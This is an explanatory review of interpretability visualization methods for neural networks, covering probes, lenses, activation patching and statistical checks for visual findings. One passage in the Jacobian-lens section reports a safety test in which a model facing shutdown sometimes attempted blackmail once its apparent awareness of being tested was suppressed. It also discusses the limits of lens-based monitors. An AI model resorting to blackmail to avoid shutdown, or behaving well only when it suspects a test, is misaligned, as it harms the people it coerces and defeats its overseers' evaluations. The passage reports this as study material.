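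Another objection is that word statistics already contain geography. "Marseille" often appears near "Mediterranean", and earlier studies had recovered rough city coordinates from word co-occurrence. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This reply addresses only how accurately the coordinates can be recovered. Llama 2 must have learned its geography from text, and the harder question is whether it uses the coordinates or whether the probe assembles them from information the model keeps for other purposes.

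The intervention evidence is stronger for time than for space. Gurnee and Tegmark found a unit in Llama-2-7B whose activation tracks release dates. They fixed it at a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19…", and the predicted decade changed in all three cases. For space, they only ablated units. In a passage calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, ablating one unit cut the probability the model gave to "Europe" to about a seventh of its original value. But this example comes from a list of the ten passages where the ablation hurt the model's predictions most, with no comparison to ablating other units. They did not test whether shifting a city's activations along the map's longitude direction makes the model describe a place further east.

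### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, drew a map without using activations. They trained three transformers on routes between Manhattan intersections, based on taxi records. Each route lists the origin and destination, followed by every turn as a compass direction. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks.

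The models did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

But accuracy on the next move can be a poor guide. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible afterwards. The random-walk model met this standard only half the time, and the other two met it 10% of the time or less.

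To draw each model's map, the researchers had the model produce routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections, then looked for a set of streets that would make those routes possible. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The map from the random-walk model contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the model's error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that random mistakes alone didn't explain the false streets in the model's map.

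They also replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones, like the detours a road closure might force. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drawing and the detours both exposed failures that the accuracy figures did not show, but they may not show what the model represents internally. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful map in the activations of the same random-walk model. They averaged the activations at each intersection into a vector, and with these vectors they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

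They then tested whether the model uses these vectors. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its current intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the correct move from the new intersection. Without the edit it never did, and with vectors for random intersections it did in 8% of cases. The model also represents how streets connect. When they inserted the vector for an intersection and then supplied a move, the vector for the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 77% of cases.

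The impossible streets arise because the model sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position on this map. The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations almost never occurred in training, and they made up 5% of the states in a rerun of the mapping test but led to 57% of the illegal moves. The control with random mislabelling could not reproduce this pattern, because it spread errors evenly along the routes. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position vector after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

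So the reconstructed map represented the random-walk model's behaviour fairly but was misleading about its activations. The original conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest routes, in which the same method could reliably identify fewer than one in five intersections.

The new study also gives a reason for caution about the world map. A linear fit on the trained model's vectors accounted for 99% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of unseen intersections, but a fit on vectors from a model with random weights still accounted for about half.

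### A grid that appears as the prompt gets longer

Geography is in the training data, but a prompt can introduce a layout the model has never seen. In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid and listed the words visited on a long random walk between neighbours. They gave this list to Llama-3.1-8B, averaged the recent activations for each word in a late layer and plotted the 16 averages with PCA. After enough steps the plot showed the grid, although they had given the layout to neither the model nor PCA.

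Park and colleagues backed up the plot by summing the squared distances between the full vectors of words that are neighbours on the grid. This sum fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. They suggested that the model first reorganizes its representations and then uses them to predict.

They also ran a small intervention in which they shifted the last word's activation along the first two PCA directions to the position of another word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. It was in 57% of cases, compared with 17% when they changed nothing. This shows that the two directions affect the answer, but the edit also makes the vector more like the other word's vector, so later layers may respond to the change of word rather than to a place on a grid.

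*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offered a simpler explanation. A model can solve the task by copying, since any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple". Induction heads do this, helped by heads that carry information from each word to the next. Arditi ablated 32 heads at a time in a model whose accuracy was about 0.90 when intact.

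| Ablated heads | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| Previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Ablating 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. So the grid can remain even when the model loses most of its ability to do the task.

The previous-token heads could also create the grid as a side effect. They add to each word's vector some information about the previous word, which is always a neighbour. Arditi imitated this by giving each of the 16 words a random vector and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors. Before this step, all the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Afterwards, two adjacent words in the middle of the grid have a cosine similarity of about 0.4, two diagonal ones about 0.1, and words three or more steps apart about 0. A PCA plot of these vectors shows a clear grid, with no language model involved.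 The imitation leaves out a lot, and Arditi notes that it doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a representation of the layout work together. They built prompts from walks on a grid or a ring, and patched the final activation from one kind of prompt into the other. In late layers this transferred almost all of the preference for one layout's neighbours, even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the receiving prompt. This is limited evidence, because those pairs could have occurred in the prompt that supplied the activation, where induction heads could have copied them. Their second experiment partly avoids this problem. They averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over many prompts and added it to new ring prompts, which moved the predictions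 45% of the way towards the grid. Control vectors had almost no effect.

A task that copying can't solve is a better test of whether the model uses the grid. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as going from each word to the one two steps below it, and then asked about a new word. Four open models reached at most about 40% accuracy on the small grid, although the layout was present in their activations. Lepori and colleagues called these representations largely "inert". Some of the models scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, did better with words arranged in a line but failed on grids.

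That conclusion depends on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the question, each with its own walk, arrangement of words and correct answers. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tried. The researchers also removed the directions in which a probe found the layout. This did more damage, relative to removing random directions, when the prompt contained worked examples.

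The layout was equally easy to recover with and without the examples, and the words kept much the same relative positions. However, the set of directions that held the layout changed. Plots of the two cases would show similar grids, and a viewer could not tell from them how much the model was using the layout.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Some shapes suit a particular calculation. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one direction, and found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Days are easy to add on a circle. If Monday is at angle 0 and each day adds a seventh of a turn, Friday is at 4/7 of a turn. Adding four days gives 8/7, which is one full turn plus a seventh, or Tuesday. On a straight line, the model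 would need a separate step to get from Sunday back to Monday.

Engels and colleagues showed with interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for such sums. They also report that the circles represent time continuously, so positions between two days have meaning.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and disputes that they form a ring. A plot of the seven days alone looks the same whether they lie on a ring or have separate directions, but blends of two days can distinguish the two. One of the paper's experiments uses 6,720 prompts that divide confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." On a ring, a blend of Monday and Thursday should stay on the rim, at Tuesday or Wednesday. If the model averages two separate directions, the blend lies on the straight line between them, about a fifth of the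 way from the centre to the rim.

Beckmann and colleagues tested a circle in the taxi model more directly. They found two directions in the model's activations that together encode the bearing of the destination, like a compass. When they set this compass to each of 16 bearings in turn, the taxi travelled on the chosen bearing with a median error of 18 degrees. It would be hard to explain how two directions could control all 16 bearings if the circle were only an effect of how the activations were drawn. Removing the compass cut the share of long journeys that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, while over 99% of moves remained legal.

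### Counting characters on a curve

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must work out how long the current line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The previously described head that links one line break to the previous one comes from this work.

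The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Families of sparse features each cover a stretch of the curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to compare the count with the line's width and estimate the space left.

To decide whether the next word fits, the model places its estimates of the characters left and the word's length along perpendicular directions. Suppose five characters are left and the next word has eight. If the model stored both numbers along one direction, it would have only their total, 13, and could not distinguish this case from one with eight characters left and a five-character word, which would fit. With perpendicular directions, a straight boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

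Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions. They also found "visual illusions", character sequences in the input that disrupt the counting mechanism.

A later study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), suggests caution about the exact shape. It fitted a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, to character counts in a line-breaking task. Ablating the helix's directions had little effect at shorter line widths but increased the error as lines got wider. Over the full range from 20 to 300 characters, the helix accounted for only 19% of the variation in the activations of a model trained on the task. In a version trained to follow the geometry, it accounted for 34%, but that version misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the first model.

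### How the shapes compare

| Shape | How researchers obtained it | Did moving along it change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| World map | A probe trained on true coordinates | Gurnee and Tegmark did not test this; changing a unit for dates changed the predicted decade |
| Manhattan streets | A reconstruction from the model's routes | Moving the taxi's internal position changed the next turn in 93% of tests |
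| Word grid | PCA, without the layout | Often, but perhaps by swapping one word for another |
| Weekday and month circles | Sparse autoencoders | Yes, in sums with days and months |
| Character-count curve | Activations and features compared with character counts | Interventions support its role in line breaks |

How researchers found a shape does not reliably show whether the model uses it. They found the word grid with PCA, without using labels, yet its role is the most disputed of the five. Finding the taxi's position vectors required a label for every intersection, but the edits to them are the most convincing because each had a single correct result that the researchers could work out from a street map. An equivalent test of the world map would move a city across a border and ask the model which country it is in.

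## Layer-by-layer readouts that the viewer can edit

A map or circle drawn from activations is hard to interpret until someone labels its points with cities or weekdays. For language models, tools called lenses convert each activation into a ranked list of tokens, so the labels come from the model's own vocabulary. The viewer can follow a prediction from layer to layer and, in some tools, change an activation and see how the answer changes.

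### The logit lens

A transformer normally applies its unembedding only after the last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies it after every layer. For an activation *h*, the scores of all the tokens are

*W*ᵤ norm(*h*),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and *W*ᵤ is the unembedding matrix. The tool repeats this for every layer and token position and shows the top token for each in a grid. A cell shows roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

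*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the top tokens at the last position are loose continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The method assumes that every layer uses the same directions for words as the last layer. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding scores "Rome" by the first and "Paris" by the second. If a middle layer represents Rome as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two numbers, the lens shows "Paris" at the middle layer, even though the model will output "Rome". Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information they rely on may never rank highly.

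*LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) added a slider for training time, which lets the viewer run the logit lens in the browser on copies of a model saved at different stages of training. One example uses Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers, and the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, was not the top prediction for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and was on top again at the end of training. It came first in only 10 of the 38 saved copies. Someone who looked only at step 8,000 and the final step would conclude that the model had learned the fact once and kept it.

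These are readouts from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's actual prediction. Okada and colleagues warn that readouts from earlier layers can be unreliable even when the tool calculates them exactly. Compressing the weights to 8 bits, a common way to make a model small enough for a browser, can also change the readouts. When they tried it, as few as 52% of the last-layer top tokens stayed the same at the end of training. LensLapse therefore stores the weights in 16 bits, which changed none of the top tokens in their test.

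### From the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum

PatchLens makes the logit lens grid editable. It runs open models on remote servers, so people can use Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from a browser without writing code. In the main example, the user enters two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same words about the Colosseum. Each prompt gets its own grid, with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Clicking a cell shows its ten highest-ranked tokens. In the cell for "Tower" at layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

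The user drags this cell onto the cell for "um" (the last piece of "Colosseum") at the same layer of the Colosseum grid. PatchLens reruns the second prompt with the copied activation in place and draws a third grid, which colours the cells whose values changed. The changed cells are all in later layers, at the same token or later ones. The final prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

Like any single patch, this one shows only that copying the activation was enough to change the answer to this prompt. The model may also store the same information elsewhere, and the answer for another pair of landmarks might depend on a different layer or position. Researchers normally test many layers, positions and prompts before drawing broader conclusions.

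Lincroft and colleagues overstate the result when they also write that the user establishes that the output depended on the tokens in the cell. The drag copies the whole activation, which contains thousands of numbers, while the cell shows only the tokens that best match it. Something the lens did not display could have caused the change. To test the displayed tokens, one would have to change only the part of the activation that corresponds to them.

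### What 61 beginners did with it

Before building the tool, Lincroft and colleagues gave 13 philosophy graduate students a programming notebook for the logit lens. One of them typed "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high in several layers before the last layer predicted "co", presumably for "copilot". The student noticed a possible stereotype but was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from it. Several students asked for a way to intervene.

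In the main study, Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned people without an AI background to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, the browser tool for GPT-2. They analysed results from 32 PatchLens users and 29 Transformer Explainer users. On a 13-question test, PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more. The study was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of 2.2 questions or more, so the tools may teach equally well, or Transformer Explainer may teach somewhat more.

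The groups behaved differently, however. Of the PatchLens users, 21 of 32 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users. Part of this gap comes from the tools' design. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with one already loaded. The PatchLens tutorial also supplied 18 example prompts, which many users adapted. One example asks the model for a favourite colour that the user claims to have mentioned earlier, to show that the model's only input is the prompt. One participant changed it to ask about a favourite pet.

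The test covered general facts about language models, such as how they produce text one token at a time. Participants did not have to interpret a patch, so it is unclear whether they understood the limits of their own experiments. PatchLens users showed signs of overconfidence, rating their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with only one for Transformer Explainer users.

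### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic presented a lens that accounts for the way directions change between layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they compute one matrix:

*J*ℓ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)]

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of rates. It gives the rate at which each number in the final activation at position *t*′ changes as each number in the layer-ℓ activation at position *t* increases slightly. E stands for the average over all starting positions *t*, all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. The lens then applies the usual output step to the result:

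softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ℓ*h*))

If *J*ℓ leaves every activation unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the earlier two-number example, *J*ℓ would swap the two numbers, turning (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the readout would correctly be "Rome".

Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens finds words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not only as the next token. On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, well before the logit lens shows "spider".

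The older tuned lens also uses a linear map for each layer, but each map is trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that this lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step. Such a map could learn that activations for spiders often lead to "eight", and display "eight" before the model has computed it.

Averaging over prompts can hide a direction that matters in every context. For example, if a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) analyses more generally which directions the average favours. Their effects grow through the layers or persist over many tokens, and stay consistent across positions and contexts.

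### Counting to five

Gurnee and colleagues published the interactive viewer they used, with an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply." A table on the left shows the top token for every layer and position. The user can select a position to see its full readout across the layers, or a layer to see its readout across the text. If the user pins a word, the viewer plots that word's rank at every layer and position.

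In its visible answer, the model counts to five. The pinned words "halfway" and "done" track the progress of the count, although neither appears in the prompt or the answer. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" rank near the top until the last few layers, where the readout switches to the next token of the count. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can hold ideas when instructed to while it does a separate task.

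The example alone is weak evidence for this, because the grid has many cells and a person chose which words to pin after seeing them. The word "introspect" might also call up related words without any introspection. Gurnee and colleagues tested the general claim by asking models to think about a topic while copying an unrelated sentence. The topic often appeared in the lens, and almost never did when the prompt didn't mention it. But mentioning the topic could have nearly as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it. The readouts therefore show that the prompt brought these concepts into the activations, but not that the model was deliberately holding them there.

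### Swapping a spider for an ant

A displayed word might also reflect a decision made elsewhere in the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. To rule it out, Gurnee and colleagues swapped pairs of words inside the model's activations. The J-lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, so they could measure how much of an activation lies along each word's direction and exchange the two amounts. If the amounts are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", they become 1 and 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. This changes much less than dragging a whole cell in PatchLens does.

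One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8", and "spider" appears in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every token position changed the answer to "6". Across 50 prompts that required a similar intermediate step, the swap produced the answer matching the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

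These answers are too specific to come from general damage, but the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8". To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

Swapping a single word can also change the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Across all such tests, though, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worst, perhaps because the lens doesn't capture how the model represents small numbers.

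### When the same word does nothing

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when that was its task, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage.

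Across eight passages, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. A viewer who saw only the grids could not tell that the model used the word in some tasks and not in others.

An empty readout can also mislead. An earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations found that the model counts characters to decide where to break a line. When Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model must have had some information about length in both cases, but the lens displayed it only when they asked about it.

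### Limits and outside reviews

Each J-lens direction belongs to one token, so a longer phrase appears in pieces. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the viewer must connect them. The lens also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or the lens can't read them.

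Two later papers question the matrix itself. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the measured effects, and proposes building the lens from those pairs alone. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) raises the more basic problem that a Jacobian also measures the effects of changes that would take an activation outside the range ordinary text produces. Under certain conditions, two models could therefore behave identically on ordinary text and still have different J-lenses.

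Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and his students built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. They reproduced several findings, including those on multilingual prompts. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. They also did not reproduce the original result on questions with an intermediate step, because swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate word. He suspects his questions were too easy.

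The reviewers also discussed the paper's comparison with global workspace theory, which says that people consciously access information when it is broadcast to many brain systems. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, called the finding a landmark but noted that a transformer largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains this broadcasting in the brain. Butlin and three co-authors considered the case for a workspace inconclusive, though the swapping experiments do not depend on the comparison.

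Nanda thinks the lens is more useful for generating hypotheses than for validating them, and expects many false positives. One of Anthropic's safety tests shows why. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model sometimes attempted blackmail, which it never did without this change. They inferred that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognized a test. Nanda points out that the removal also makes the model less likely to write those words, which could by itself change its later behaviour, although he expects some of the effect is real.

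Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to flag conversations for human review, but not relying on it alone for monitoring. Anthropic took a similar view in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools that translate internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

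### TalkTuner: a chatbot's estimate of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from a Harvard group that included Viégas and Wattenberg, describes TalkTuner, an editable readout for chatbot users rather than researchers. A panel beside the chat window shows the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Linear probes compute these estimates from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model and update them as the conversation continues. The user can also set an attribute by hand. TalkTuner then shifts the activations along a direction obtained from a probe, and the chatbot adapts its later answers to the new value.

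The probes were accurate on test conversations, but language models wrote those conversations by playing each kind of user. Real people may not talk like these characters, and a probe can learn the stereotypes used to write them. A wrong estimate on the panel could therefore come from the probe rather than the chatbot. The controls provide better evidence, because a change in the answers shows that the direction affects what the chatbot writes.

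In a study with 19 participants, people liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control of the conversation. The panel also helped them expose biased behaviour, because they could change one attribute, ask the same question again and compare the answers.

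## From a visible pattern to a tested cause

TalkTuner's users could test for themselves what the panel displayed. In most of the other cases, researchers had to design a test, and some never did. The table lists one inference from each of the ten cases.

| Case | Pattern seen | Inference drawn | Test applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Playground | A few early units already match the output | Many other units matter little | None reported | Open, though a user can set weights to 0 and see |
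| Embedding Projector | Translations cluster by meaning | The model has an interlingua | Comparison of activations across 103 languages | Only partial sharing between languages |
| LSTMVis | The same units stay on across noun phrases | The network learned about phrases | PCA plot of all annotated phrases | The pattern held; its use is untested |
| Feature visualization | Synthesized images show curves | The units detect curves | Drawn curves and a hand-built copy | Held |
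| HeadVis | A head attends to places that do not belong | It avoids members of the same group | 185 generated sentences | Held there, but hard to see in real text |
| BERT's geometry | Distances between words match parse trees | BERT represents grammar | Edits to the tree distances | Changed BERT's choice of verb, but not in every version |
| Attribution graphs | "Dallas" activates "Texas" | The model first identifies the state | Swap of Texas features for California ones | Held for this prompt |
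| Othello-GPT | A nonlinear probe reads the board | The network has a nonlinear board | Edits to single squares; new labels | The board held, "nonlinear" did not |
| World map | A probe's predictions form a map | Llama 2 represents location | Probes trained without one country | Weak support; its use is untested |
| Jacobian lens | "Spider" appears before "8" | The model first identifies the animal | Swap of "spider" for "ant" | Held in 54% to 70% of similar prompts |

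In four of these cases (BERT, the Dallas prompt, Othello-GPT and the Jacobian lens), researchers changed activations inside the network, and the main inference held up each time. Four cases is a small sample, and teams may not publish interventions that fail. The cases that remain open usually still need an intervention.

### Three ways for a picture to mislead

A visible pattern may come from the drawing method, as when t-SNE shows clumps in random noise. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the pattern is also present in the original vectors and whether the same method produces a similar one from random data.

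If a picture depends on a probe, as the world map does, the pattern may come from the probe rather than the network. Training probes on randomized networks or with arbitrary labels gives an idea of how much a probe can produce by itself.

Finally, the network may contain the information without using it, as seems to be the case with phrase boundaries in BERT. A better plot or probe could not have revealed this.

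### Exploring and confirming

The statistician John Tukey championed exploratory data analysis, which *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) describes as a "free-wheeling search for structure". Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. According to *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018), Tukey called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmatory. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction between exploration and confirmation for feature visualization.

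A plot chosen because it is the most striking of many may be striking only by chance. Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, illustrates this with randomly generated data about a charity worker who wants to know which thank-you gift brings donors back. He looks at charts covering ten years, and only 2016, the year of the USB drive, stands out. A colleague tests that year on the same data and gets *p* = 0.028, which looks significant. With ten independent looks and a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. When another colleague corrects for all ten comparisons, *p* rises to about 0.3.

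Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people report false findings when they explore data visually. They generated artificial data about shopping and sleep, so they knew which relationships were real, and asked people to explore it with interactive charts and write down reliable findings. More than 60% of the findings were false. But the rate depends on the task. Sarma (2024) points out that these participants had to report "any reliable observations", and cites a false-finding rate of about 20% from another study, in which people had specific tasks.

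Zgraggen and colleagues found two remedies that worked about equally well: testing each finding on new data, and correcting for every comparison the person had made, including those that led nowhere. The charity would have to wait a year for new data, but a researcher studying a neural network can usually run it on thousands of new inputs the same day, so there is little excuse for testing a hypothesis only on the examples that suggested it. New inputs help rule out patterns that appeared by chance in the first sample, but not errors that recur in every sample, since new photographs of tench, for example, would still contain hands.

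Not everyone accepts the division. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog is titled *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025), and Buja and colleagues also think a strict dichotomy is too simple. They argue that a discovery in a plot amounts to rejecting a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find. For example, someone who sees a trend in a scatterplot has rejected the idea that the two variables are unrelated. On this view, looking at a plot is already a kind of test, but one with an unknown error rate. An untested pattern is still just as risky, but treating looking as a test suggests a way to measure the risk.

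### Hiding the real plot among decoys

Buja and colleagues' method is the line-up, named after the police procedure. In one example, they test whether American cities with milder climates have more expensive housing. The analyst shuffles the housing costs among the cities 19 times and draws a scatterplot each time. These decoys contain the same numbers as the real data, but the shuffling removes any link between climate and cost. A computer places the real plot at a random position among them, and a person who has never seen it picks the plot that looks most different.

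If climate and cost are unrelated, only chance distinguishes the real plot from the shuffled ones, and the person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick therefore gives *p* = 0.05. Adding viewers can provide stronger evidence. If three out of five independent viewers pick the real plot, the probability of at least that many correct picks by chance is about 0.001. A correct pick is weaker evidence when there are fewer decoys. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) hides one real map of cancer deaths in Texas among five simulated ones, so a single correct pick gives only *p* = 1/6.

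The line-up's main advantage over an ordinary test is that viewers do not have to decide in advance what to look for. Anyone who has already seen the real plot cannot be a viewer, because they may recognize it. Buja and colleagues also propose showing people mostly decoys, to measure how often they see structure where none exists.

The same test would suit LSTMVis's PCA plot of noun and verb phrases. The decoys would keep every point in place and shuffle the labels. If viewers could pick out the real plot, that would show that the points' positions are related to phrase type. But the test couldn't rule out that the units might be responding to particular words, because shuffling the labels breaks that link too. To rule this out, the decoys would have to preserve the link between words and activations.

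Decoys, or fake datasets, matter most when the method searches for separation between groups. *Carl Morris Symposium on Large-Scale Data Inference (2/3)* (2012), a blog account of a conference, describes a talk on a method that looks for the flat projection best separating the groups in high-dimensional data. The real data separated well, but many of the decoys separated even better. The Embedding Projector's custom axes have the same weakness.

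### Randomized networks as decoys

Probes call for a different kind of decoy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper proposes an equivalent check for neural networks: run the whole analysis again on networks with random weights. If *B* is the number of random networks and *k* of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

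*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 19 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/20, the same as in a line-up with 19 decoys.

The paper applies this test to three probes, with 100 randomized networks for each. The first uses BERT's activations to predict whether a film review is positive. It did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but not significantly better than on the randomized versions. A probe for parts of speech did better on the trained BERT than on the randomized versions only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because even a random network passes on which words it received, and the words reveal a lot about both properties.

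The third probe repeats part of the world map experiment on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The randomized networks kept the trained token embeddings, which are the vectors for pieces of text, and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the trained layers add to the map, but in this model much of it is already in the embeddings of a place's name.

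### When a successful patch misleads

If only an intervention can establish that a network uses something, it might seem better to skip the pictures and let an optimizer find the right intervention. Such a method searches for a direction *v*, of length 1, along which patching changes the output in the desired way. If the activations from two runs are *h*₁ and *h*₂, the patch replaces *h*₂ with

*h*₂ + (*v* · *h*₁ − *v* · *h*₂)*v*.

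This copies the first run's value along *v* and leaves the rest of *h*₂ unchanged, whereas the Eiffel Tower patch copied a whole activation.

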